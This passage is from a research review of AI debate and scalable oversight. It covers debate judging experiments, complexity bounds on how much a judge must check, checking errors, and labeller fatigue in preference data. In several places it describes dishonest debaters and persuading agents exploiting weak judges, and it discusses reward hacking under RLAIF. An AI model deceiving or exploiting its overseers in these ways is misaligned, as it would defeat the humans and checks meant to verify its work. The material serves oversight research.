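In the other three conditions, the average judge would have scored better by reporting 50% at the start and hearing nothing, which scores −1, even though these judges were right 74% to 80% of the time. The length penalty explains part of this, but removing it would only raise the three averages to about −1. Confident mistakes explain the rest. Compared with reporting 50%, a correct verdict at 99% gains about one point and a wrong one loses 5.6, so someone who always reports 99% must be right more than 85% of the time to match someone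 who always reports 50%. Accuracy counts confident and hesitant mistakes equally, so a developer who only needs a yes or no might still want these judges' verdicts, but one who relies on their stated confidence would be worse off than with no judge.

One question shows how differently the four conditions could go. A Soviet spy called Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans, and the judge must decide whether he wants to use them as scapegoats (the correct answer) or to cause trouble for the Americans. Michael and colleagues picked the transcripts for this question as illustrations, so they are not typical.

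- In the human debate, the judge gave the wrong answer 70% after the first round and only 40% after the second. In the third, the honest debater quoted Pashkov planting the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge finished 99% sure of the right answer.
- In the human consultancy, the consultant argued for the wrong answer. The judge spent 11 rounds asking for evidence, returned to 50% again and again, and finally gave the wrong answer 60%. The score was about −1.8.
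- In the AI debate, the two copies of GPT-4 kept repeating the same quotations. After seven rounds, the judge wrote "circular at this point" and gave the right answer 65%, for a score of about −0.9.
- In the AI consultancy, the consultant argued for the right answer and the judge was 99% sure of it after three rounds.

The judge in the consultancy continued despite learning almost nothing from the extra rounds. After reviewing cases like this, the participants advised judges of AI debaters to consider stopping with low confidence if the debaters aren't providing much information. Repetition was common in the AI debates, where 35% of the quoted material had already appeared, compared with 3% in human debates.

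### Verdicts given too early

Judges of human debates sometimes made the opposite mistake. In one debate, the judge had to decide whether a narrator called Robert, who had killed a man, was at odds with himself or completely ruled by cold logic. The honest debater quoted a tear running down Robert's cheek. The dishonest debater quoted Robert saying that he did not comprehend hate, fear, joy or love. The judge put a 70% probability on cold logic, the wrong answer, and ended the debate after one round, writing that there was "likely to be no follow up".

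Michael and colleagues present this as a highly confident judgment, but 70% is not very confident. At that credence, becoming certain would have justified up to 17 more rounds. The judge's mistake was expecting too little from the next round, or perhaps not wanting to read it, and better calibration would not have fixed that.

Of the 24 wrong verdicts in human debates, six (25%) came after a single round and two (8%) came right after the judge changed their mind. These are very few cases. The researchers also read each one knowing that the judge had been wrong, which makes it easier to see the stopping point as premature.

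The larger problem is that Michael and colleagues do not report when judges stopped in the 130 debates that were judged correctly, so the 25% figure cannot show whether one-round verdicts were wrong more often than later ones. If 13 of the correct verdicts came after one round, 6 of the 19 one-round verdicts would be wrong, an error rate of 32%, compared with 13% for longer debates. If 32 correct verdicts came after one round, the error rate for one-round verdicts would be 16%, the same as for all debates.

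The published averages limit the possibilities a little. With an average of 2.7 rounds and a standard deviation of 1.1, at most about 30% of the debates can have ended after one round. At least 13% of the verdicts reached after one round must therefore have been wrong, so they can't have been much more reliable than the rest.

Even if a study reported every stopping time, it would be hard to tell from error rates whether a second round helps, because judges choose when to stop. They probably stop early on questions that look easy, so a low error rate on those questions would not show that a second round was useless. If judges stopped because both debaters were unclear, a second round might not have helped even where the error rate was high.

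Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for at least one more round after the first round or after they change their minds. There is a good argument for requiring a second round, because the debaters write their opening statements at the same time and cannot reply to each other until then. If the rule had corrected all eight mistakes, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since some judges would have stayed wrong and others might have switched away from the right answer.

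The rule has two weaknesses. After the opening statements, the debaters speak in a fixed order, so the second debater always has the last word. An extra round lets the first debater answer the previous speech, but the second debater can then make a new claim that nobody answers. The rule also can't make judges pay attention, and a judge who wanted to stop may only skim the compulsory round. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had already made.

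The researchers' other suggestion, a stronger incentive to be correct, works only if judges care about the score. The judge in the debate about Robert already had far more to gain than the 0.05 that another round would have taken off the score.

A small randomised experiment could test the compulsory round. When a judge asked to stop, the software would record the verdict and, in a random half of debates, run one more round before asking for a verdict again. This would show how many wrong verdicts the extra round corrected, how many right ones it overturned, and how much reading it added.

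### What later rounds add

The stopping rule assumes that another round may give the judge new information. Elasky and colleagues tested this assumption in their 2026 experiment with model judges. A critic read a proposer's solution and gave reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with it. Two rounds of rebuttals followed. In a shorter version, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first message.

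The study measures judges by macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions. This prevents a judge from doing well by calling every solution correct. On one set of problems, such a judge would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

In the three pairings where debate beat consultancy, the margin was 14 to 16 points on a hundred-point scale, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. One of the 14-point gains fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. It fell to 3.3 with the original prompt and a judge as large as the critic, because the stronger judge could find more of the errors alone.

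Removing the rebuttals made almost no difference. In these three pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of the problems. The rebuttals were also expensive, roughly doubling the number of tokens that the models processed for each problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics problems, for a total of eight settings:

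| Problems | Stronger model / judge | With rebuttals | First message only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 |
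| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 |

Macro-F1 was higher with rebuttals in four settings and lower in the other four. The largest difference was in mathematics with the weakest judge, where macro-F1 was lower with rebuttals. This is good evidence that a developer using a similar set-up to label answers could leave out the rebuttals.

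The experiment's design helps explain the result, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer. Judging from Elasky and colleagues' figures, it did so in 67% to 82% of cases, depending on the pairing, which left the two with nothing to argue about. Michael objected in a comment on the results that the method sounded more like "a scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were not adversarial and said they wanted to test adversarial ones too.

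The judges may also have copied the critic. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it caught) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from judges accepting a better classifier's answers without checking them. The critic could not change sides after its first message, so the rebuttals would add nothing for a judge that adopted the critic's position.

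Another round helps little if the judge doesn't check what it is told. In one programming problem, the critic's final rebuttal made the decisive point that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly replied that the code handled zero as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Rebuttals could matter more when developers train models on the verdicts. Elasky and colleagues trained no models, so their debaters had no chance to adapt. A debater in training might learn to avoid a false claim because the opponent could expose it in the next round. The possibility of a reply would then improve the first message, even if judges rarely needed to read the reply. Michael and colleagues make a similar argument for debates with no fixed end, where a debater can never be sure of having the last word. Deleting the rebuttals from finished transcripts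 cannot measure this effect. In the first version of their post, Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals add nothing or debaters would learn to use them better with training.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives some support to the more hopeful view. It compares training on a single statement, a statement with a reply, and a statement with a reply and a rebuttal, using a judge too weak to solve the problems alone. The judge's verdicts stayed closest to the truth with the rebuttal and drifted furthest from it with the single statement, and the trained model's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weak judge and a rebuttal led to nearly the same accuracy as training with a standard judge and no rebuttal. In the previous study, the weakest judge gained nothing from rebuttals. Training could explain the difference, but so could the tasks and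 the models.

Later rounds may also help more when the judge is a person. Elasky and colleagues' judges could see the whole problem and solution from the start, so rebuttals could add only arguments. In the QuALITY debates, the judge could not see the story, and each round of human debate revealed about 360 characters of new quotations from it. Human judges could also ask for the information they needed. In the debate about Pashkov, the judge asked the honest debater about the Cubans' arrest and how Pashkov had framed them, and the answer settled the question.

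Model judges differ in whether debate helps them. In one version of Carro and colleagues' test, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. A result from one model judge is therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to a second or third round.

Human debates have not yet provided a direct answer either. The 0.09 bits per round that Michael and colleagues report is an average over whole debates, so the first round may have supplied most of the information. Their judges stated a credence after every round, so the rounds could be compared, but only in debates that judges chose to continue, which were probably the harder ones.

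## What a judge can settle with only a few checks

Most of what a judge reads in a debate doesn't affect the verdict. If a debater could point the judge to the part that does affect it, the judge could settle even a very long debate quickly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the judge would need to read only a small part of the debate.

### Reading one step out of a billion

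The theory covers yes-or-no questions whose answer follows from *n* bits of input by a procedure that everyone knows. Alice argues for no and Bob argues for yes, and they take turns writing bits. The judge then looks up bits of the input or the transcript one at a time, and can choose each one based on those already read. A set of debate rules is valid only if the debater with the right answer can always win, whatever the other one writes. Debate query complexity is the smallest number of look-ups that is always enough under some valid set of rules.

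The proof relies on cross-examination. Any such procedure can take the form of a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, ending with 0, which means no.
2. Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs, or accepts Alice's account.
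3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, looks up its output and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit together.

If the true answer is yes, Alice must either write a gate output that doesn't follow from the gate's inputs or admit that the final output is 1, because a circuit in which every gate is right ends in the right answer. Bob wins by pointing to whichever she did. If the true answer is no, Alice writes the real outputs and Bob has no error to point to. When a gate takes its input from the question, the judge looks up that bit in the question, so Alice cannot invent it.

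The judge saves almost no reading on a small question. A circuit needs seven gates to find out whether an odd number of eight bits are 1. Naming one gate takes three bits and checking it takes another three, so the judge reads six bits instead of eight. But naming one of *s* steps takes only log₂(*s*) bits, so the judge reads log₂(*s*) + 3 bits in total, or about 33 for a billion steps.

Alice has to write out all one billion steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a shorter debate, in which the two sides take turns choosing the next gate as they trace a path back through the circuit from the answer to a single bit of the question. The judge reads every move, so the amount of reading depends on how many levels the circuit has. With a thousand levels and a million gates, the judge would read about 1,001 bits, compared with 23 under cross-examination.

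### The main theorem and the lower bound

Cross-examination can also replace most of the judge's own reasoning. If a judge could decide a debate in polynomial time after reading all of it, Alice can end the debate by writing out every step the judge would have taken to reach a verdict. Bob then points to a step she got wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

This leads to the main theorem. In debates of polynomial length, polynomial-time judges who read everything can settle exactly the same questions as judges who read a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the question's length. Strictly, the theorem concerns the class PSPACE/poly, which extends PSPACE by allowing the judge a fixed set of notes for each length of question.

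For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge needs to look up around 20 bits, however hard the problem is. This is a little optimistic, because 20 is just the base-2 logarithm of a million, and the number of steps in the judge's reasoning may grow faster than the length of the question. If the number of steps grows with the square of the length, their formula gives 43 bits, and if it grows with the cube, 63 bits, both of which are still very small.

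The judge cannot read much less than this. After each bit, the judge can go to one of two places next, so a judge who reads *ℓ* bits has at most 2^*ℓ* − 1 places they might look. If a bit of the question is not among those places, changing it can't directly change what the judge sees. In the odd-or-even question, changing any bit changes the right answer, so every bit must be among them. A question like this with *n* bits therefore takes at least log₂(*n*) look-ups, or about 20 for a million bits. A judge who may choose look-ups at random, and may be wrong up to a third of the time, can save only about three of them.

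Proving a higher minimum for a specific problem would be hard. Proving that an efficiently solvable problem needs just six more look-ups than log₂(*n*) would also prove that it needs a circuit of at least 8*n* gates. The best bound of this kind that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5*n*.

### What the theorem assumes

Both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Alice can always write out a correct computation and Bob can always find the broken gate. A real opponent may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw. Recursive debate protocols, such as the one by Li and colleagues, are meant to address this problem. The transcript can also be any length.

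Another assumption is that the debaters know exactly how the judge reasons, because Alice has to write out the judge's steps in advance. Nobody can do this for a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters cannot inspect.

The judge must also be able to tell whether a single step is right without redoing the whole task. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* identifies this requirement as a practical obstacle, because checking a solution can require working out the answer independently. For example, every line of a solution may be true even though the solution overlooks a possible case. Bob could object to the omission, but the judge would have to work out whether the missing case matters.

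Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. Thirty of the 33 bits only give the number of the disputed step, and software could take the judge straight there. Checking the step would then take seconds if it were an AND gate, but could take an afternoon if it were an inference in a legal argument.

### When the judge can misread

The proof assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that each of the 33 readings has an independent 1% chance of error. The chance that all of them are right is

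0.99³³ ≈ 0.72

or 72%. To have a 95% chance of reading everything correctly, the judge could make no more than about one error in 640 readings.

These errors mostly help a dishonest Alice. If Alice is honest, a judge who misreads the gate's number checks a different gate, which is also correct, so Alice still wins. She can lose only if the judge makes an error in the last three readings, which happens at most 3% of the time. If Alice has lied about a single gate, any error in the 30 bits of its number sends the judge to a correct gate, and the judge misses the lie. This happens 26% of the time. Rules that look fair can therefore favour whichever side writes the long computation.

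Rereading would help if the errors were independent. A judge who read every bit three times and went with the majority would reduce the error rate per bit from 1% to 0.03%. The chance of getting all 33 bits right would rise to 99%, with 99 readings in total. But human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors, as Recchia and colleagues point out. Someone who misunderstands an inference may misunderstand it the same way each time they read it.

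### Two ways a check can fail

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) accounts for the judge's mistakes in the theory. Its setting is closer to consultancy than to debate. One language model defends a claim, and a person tests the claim with a series of checks. The person rejects the claim if it fails a check, accepts it after enough passed checks, and rejects it by default if the budget runs out first.

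A false claim can survive a check for two reasons. The check may miss the problem even when the person carries it out correctly; *q* is an upper limit on how often this happens. The person may also carry out the check wrongly; *c* is a lower limit on how often they get it right. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person botches. It therefore passes any given check with a probability of at most

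1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

For example, suppose a check exposes a false claim half the time and the person carries it out correctly 90% of the time. A false claim then passes up to 55% of the time. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, the person must see it pass six checks in a row, because 0.55⁵ is just over 5%. If the person made no mistakes, five checks would be enough.

Mistakes also cause people to reject true claims. The chance of accepting a true claim is guaranteed to be at least the product, over all the checks, of the probability that the model answers adequately and the probability that the person checks correctly. Even if the model always answers adequately, a person who gets each of six checks right 90% of the time is only guaranteed a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of accepting a true claim. They might reject nearly half of true claims to keep out the false ones.

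A review can therefore be too short to exclude false claims or so long that it rejects most true ones. In one of Zhang and colleagues' numerical examples, a false claim passes a correct check 20% of the time. The reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each check, as it might with fatigue. Any review of 2 to 11 checks is guaranteed to meet the example's targets of accepting at most 10% of false claims and rejecting at most 20% of true ones.

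The number of checks a judge needs depends mainly on how much each one can reveal. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two 20 × 20 tables of numbers, A and B, to get C. The judge could multiply A and B again, but it is quicker to pick a random list *t* of zeros and ones and compare A(B*t*) with C*t*. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, five of these tests keep false acceptances below 3.3% and accept at least 91% of true claims. This meets their targets of 5% and 90%, but four tests would be too few to meet both targets and six would be too many.

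One full multiplication would miss the 5% target, because the person is assumed to get it wrong 6.2% of the time. This comparison depends heavily on how mentally demanding the multiplication is assumed to be. If that value were half as large, the single check would meet both targets too.

A conference schedule is much harder to check in this way. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a schedule of ten sessions has 100 requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. If the schedule breaks only one of them, a random check has a 1 in 100 chance of selecting it. A person with 90% reliability would need 332 passed checks to accept the schedule at the 5% level, and 20 checks would expose the problem only about one time in six. Checking all 100 requirements once would be better.

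An opponent who knows the schedule could name the speaker with overlapping sessions. The person would then need only one check, and would catch the conflict 90% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof saves checks for the same reason: Bob knows where to look. Without Bob, a judge checking gates at random would almost never find the one bad gate among a billion.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet tested whether people can carry out these checks reliably. Measuring average accuracy would not be enough, because the guarantee needs a level of reliability that holds even when a model gives accurate answers in a form that makes them unusually hard to check.

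Their simulations used a second language model in place of the person and left out the prescribed checks, so they can't provide the missing numbers. They show that a reviewer's approval can become uninformative on difficult tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers unchanged, and 67% of its correct ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the correct ones.

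### Judges who can follow only a few statements

A judge can check every step of an argument without being able to follow the whole. In 2018, Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements whose judge could understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, this judge could still settle every problem in PSPACE if the statements could be long enough. Similarly, an amateur can judge a game of Go between much stronger players by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score, without understanding why the players made their moves.

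Irving and colleagues also give the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that a particular lemma contains the first mistake. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference. Both agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that this makes the free functor unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that Alice is wrong. Alice can't switch to a different objection, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is.

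Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this example unsettling. A debater might include a step that looks logical but has a hidden flaw, and a judge with such a narrow view might be weaker or make more errors. For instance, a debater could change a word's meaning between statements 5 and 60, and each statement would look fine on its own. The opponent would have to notice the change and quote both uses together. The judge would then be relying on the debaters to remember earlier statements, which works only if the honest debater does it well.

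Some evidence suggests that people struggle to judge steps in isolation. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their assessments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### When a few questions are worse than none

In the proofs, the opponent chooses the check that decides the case, but judges who choose their own checks may choose badly. In a 2026 experiment with language models, judges who could check a few facts made more mistakes than judges who could not check any.

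The experimenter wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, and generated 106 questions about them. One was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economic position compared with its rival's. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. There were three debates per question, 318 in total.

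The judge could not see the description but could ask an oracle, another copy of the 70B model, whether the text supported an assertion from the debate. The oracle could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". One judge was the same 70B model as the debaters, and the other was a smaller 8B model. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge | Debates |
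| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% | 318 |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% | 318 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% | 318 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% | 318 |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested | 39 |

One question raised the larger judge's wrong verdicts from 6 to 28, which is too large a change to put down to chance. The smaller judge's wrong verdicts also increased with one question, but that could easily be noise. The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence too, because it covers only 39 debates, and a judge that was wrong 1.9% of the time would get all 39 right almost half the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 20 questions are better than none.

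The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions and wrongly with them, and found two main causes.

- The judge asked about a true, or roughly true, statement by the honest debater, and the oracle indicated that it was false. This accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.
- The judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed it, and the judge took this as a reason to believe the whole case. This accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes.

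In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid, but not whether anyone had disputed the penalty. The oracle should have replied "not addressed", but it replied "no". The judge had added an irrelevant detail to its question, and the answer made the honest debater seem to be lying.

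Oracle errors probably don't explain the whole effect. If 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes with one question had not happened, it would still have been wrong about 4% of the time, twice as often as with no questions. This estimate is rough because the 60% covers several question limits and the judge might have made other mistakes with a better oracle.

Irrelevant facts are a more general problem, because a better oracle would still confirm them. A dishonest debater can include any number of true statements that have no bearing on the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, a false answer would pass such a check nearly every time, so passing it is no evidence that the answer is true, but the judge treated it as evidence. The debaters also could not respond after the oracle replied, so the honest one could not explain that the confirmed fact was irrelevant.

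The questions may have exaggerated the harm from checks. A judge that knew nothing about the worlds was right 98% of the time, so the honest case must usually have been easy to recognise from the arguments alone. Checks could therefore raise accuracy by at most two percentage points, but could lower it by much more. They might help more in debates where both sides sound equally convincing. The result also comes from two models of the same family, and Carro and colleagues found that weaker models can respond to debate quite differently from people.

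### Four cells of an image

In 2026, another group revisited the image game from the original debate proposal by Irving and colleagues. The proposal had compared debate only with showing the judge randomly chosen pixels, which left open whether a single helpful agent would have done as well. The new experiment divided each image into 36 cells and let the judge, a small image classifier, see four of them. In consultancy, one agent named what the image showed and chose all four cells. In debate, the agent and an opponent chose two each.

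Four well-chosen cells are enough for the judge to classify handwritten digits accurately. It was right 60.6% of the time with random cells and 99.2% of the time with cells chosen to help it as much as possible, the same as a similar classifier that saw the whole image. So the difficulty was getting an agent to choose helpful cells when its goal was to persuade.

The experimenters began with a judge that had learned from random cells and did not adapt to the agents. They calculated the agents' best moves exactly and measured how often the agent named the correct answer. They used three sets of images, each in its original form and in a version altered so that simple differences between the classes did not reveal the answer. For comparison, they calculated how often an agent would be right if it named the answer the judge favoured on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells.

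| Images | Consultancy | Debate, one cell per turn | Average over random cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 90.4% | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| Digits, altered | 72.0% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Clothing | 72.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| Clothing, altered | 50.6% | 73.6% | 72.5% |
| Animals and vehicles | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Animals and vehicles, altered | 31.5% | 40.3% | 44.4% |

Debate beat consultancy on all six sets, by 5 to 23 percentage points. A consultant who could choose any cells could find unusual combinations that made the judge confident in a wrong answer. The consultant's answers became less accurate as it got better at searching. In debate, an opponent controlled half the cells, which made such combinations much harder to produce.

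Averaging over random cells, with no opponent, worked about as well as debate. The experimenters conclude that the opponent mainly stopped the agent from exploiting the judge's weaknesses, rather than helping the judge work out the answer. Random sampling depends on random evidence being informative. This is true for pictures of digits, but random lines from a long book would rarely help anyone answer a question about the plot.

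Debate lost its advantage when the experimenters trained a separate judge on the evidence from each method. These judges also saw which answer the agent had named. On the original digits, consultancy led to the right answer 94.4% of the time. Debate did so 93.4% to 94.1% of the time, depending on the scoring rule, when each side chose its two cells together, and about 88% to 89% when the sides alternated. On the altered clothing images, consultancy led to the right answer 75.5% of the time, compared with 75.4% to 76.2% for debate when each side chose its cells together and 65.5% to 67.5% when the sides alternated.

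The experimenters could not explain why alternating did worse. One possible reason is that every method had the same search budget, so alternating agents could consider only six cells per turn.

The trained judges had learned to accept the agent's answer almost every time. They could still penalise an agent whose cells showed that its answer was wrong, and the agents chose their answers accordingly, so the judges were less naive than this sounds. A person without this training might be closer to the first judge, which agents could exploit. But people know that a consultant is trying to persuade them, and the first judge could not take that into account.

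Splitting the cells equally between the two sides also put debate at a disadvantage. A consultant could use all four cells to support its answer, while in debate the agent had only two, and the other two went to an opponent trying to undermine its answer. The experimenters defend giving both methods four cells, since a good method should do better with the same amount of evidence, but they suggest trying three cells for the agent and one for the opponent.

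They suspect that debate helps more when the judge has the evidence but lacks the ability to work through it, as in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof. Experiments with language have so far suggested the opposite. Elasky and colleagues summarize earlier work in which debate did well against consultancy when the judge could not see the text, but had a smaller advantage in mathematics, coding and logic. Quotations may suit debate better than cells of an image, because one line of a story can refute a claim outright, while a few cells usually fit several answers.

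## How fatigue changes judgments during labelling work

Zhang and colleagues' example assumed that the reviewer's reliability fell by 0.1 percentage points with each check. Measuring the actual decline would require people who judge for long stretches, and the debate experiments are too small for that. The best evidence comes from labelling work, where people judge hundreds or thousands of short items and software records the time of each answer. Most studies of this work found that people got faster without getting noticeably worse. The clearest decline was in a project with three labellers, and tiredness is only one possible cause.

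### Signs of tiredness in the data

Time per item is hard to interpret as a sign of fatigue, because a tired person may react more slowly or may hurry to finish, and practice also makes people faster. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people decided which of two social media posts a moderator should review first. They took 31.7 seconds over the first pair, 21.1 over the second and 13.2 over the fifteenth. More than half of that drop came between the first and second pairs, which looks much more like learning than tiredness.

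A drop in effort is more worrying when people skip part of the work. The fact-checkers in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) spent less time on later statements and ran fewer web searches. They may have learned to search efficiently or settled for less evidence. The study lists fatigue, boredom and learning as possible reasons, but its results can't show which of them applied.

Long runs of the same label can mean that a labeller is repeating the last answer without reading, but runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. Falling agreement between labellers can mean that some have become careless. If everyone tires in the same way, though, agreement can stay high or even rise.

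Tired labellers might also rely more on surface features such as length or a confident tone. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that labellers tend to skip the later part of a response, especially one they go on to reject, so they may miss a flaw near the end. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people preferred the better of two outputs 66.9% of the time, and length could account for about two-thirds of the margin above the 50% expected by chance. The better outputs were usually longer, so this need not reflect a bias towards length. Neither result shows that labellers rely more on length as they tire. Researchers could test this by checking whether length or confident wording predicts people's choices more strongly at the end of a session than at the start.

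### Random errors and shared shifts

Whether tiredness matters for a trained model depends on the kind of error it causes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, represent a careless labeller as someone who flips a coin. Suppose careful labellers prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and 30% of all labels are coin flips. A then receives

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

or 71% of the labels. As with independent verdicts, more labels recover the right ranking, and a majority of 15 favours A 96% of the time.

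Collecting more labels does not correct the size of the preference, because the share favouring A settles at 71% instead of 80%. A standard reward model turns a preference rate *p* into a score difference of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). That difference would be 0.90 here instead of 1.39, so the model would still score A higher, but by too little.

Fatigue is more harmful when it shifts tired labellers' judgments in the same direction. Suppose answer A is short and correct, while answer B is long and slightly wrong. Fresh labellers prefer A 60% of the time. Tired labellers favour the longer answer and prefer A only 35% of the time. If half the labels come from tired people, A receives 47.5% of them on average. Collecting more labels under the same conditions then makes the wrong result more likely. A majority of 101 labels picks B about 69% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 does so about 94% of the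 time.

Labelling conditions can shift many people's answers in the same direction. In an experiment described in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when they were asked about it before offensive language, and in 39.3% when they were asked about it after. Question order caused this difference, not fatigue, but the result shows that a shared shift can be large.

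### A hypothesis about distressed raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this reasoning to people who label under sustained stress. They suggest that such raters come to prefer responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and unconditionally. Sustained stress is broader than fatigue, since it could come from disturbing material or poor working conditions as well as long hours.

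Their paper contains a mathematical argument with illustrative numbers and a plan for an audit, but no measurements of raters or models. In one example, 20% of labels come from raters whose state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. This raises the overall preference rate for that kind of response from 50% to 53%, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.12. Further training multiplies the odds of the model producing it by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3, so a small shift in the labels can become a large change in behaviour.

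Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish a shared shift from correlation between raters. If judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes a shift harder to measure but does not change its average size. Independent raters can produce the same shift if enough of them are in the same state.

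Testing a reward model on held-out labels would not reveal the problem if those labels came from the same strained workforce. The proposed audit instead examines models' responses to 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Software would measure features such as how soon a response validates the user's feelings. A pilot would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B.

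The pilot could show that the measurements work, but not that raters' states caused any difference between the stages, because the training data and methods also differ and GPT-4o, another AI model, supplied preference ratings. A more direct test would check whether raters' preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to distressing content. Only the companies hold the records needed for that test. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, so it is unclear how many preference raters work under similar conditions.

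### Seven batches of Setswana tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) records in detail how labelling changed over a project. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled the sentiment of 65 tweets in training and then seven batches of 500. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from random labelling. The score fell from 92 in the first batch to 82 in the fourth, 64 in the fifth and 60 in the seventh. If the calculation used all five available labels, these scores mean that two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. Reporting only the combined score of 76, which counts as excellent by the usual convention, would have hidden the decline.

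The average length of a run of identical labels rose from about 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was clear for two annotators and weak for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret it as a sign that annotators were starting to label without much thought.

A comparison with chance helps here. If tweets arrive in random order and each label has a fixed share *p*, the average run is about

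1 / (1 − Σp²)

The final labels were about 15% positive, 41% negative and 42% neutral, so runs of identical labels would average 1.56 tweets if each label were independent of the last. The early runs were slightly shorter than this, perhaps because people expect labels to alternate. An annotator could raise the average to 1.7–1.9 by copying the previous label on only 8% to 18% of tweets. But someone who read every tweet carefully and labelled 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would also average 1.85. The longer runs are therefore weak evidence of inattentive labelling unless the mix of labels stayed the same.

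Labelling speed and the point in the academic term also changed between batches. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Tweets that caused disagreement took about as long to label as the others. The first three batches coincided with ordinary lectures, the fifth with end-of-quarter tests and deadlines, and the seventh with end-of-semester preparation.

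The average time between the first and last annotators' labels on a tweet also grew, from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
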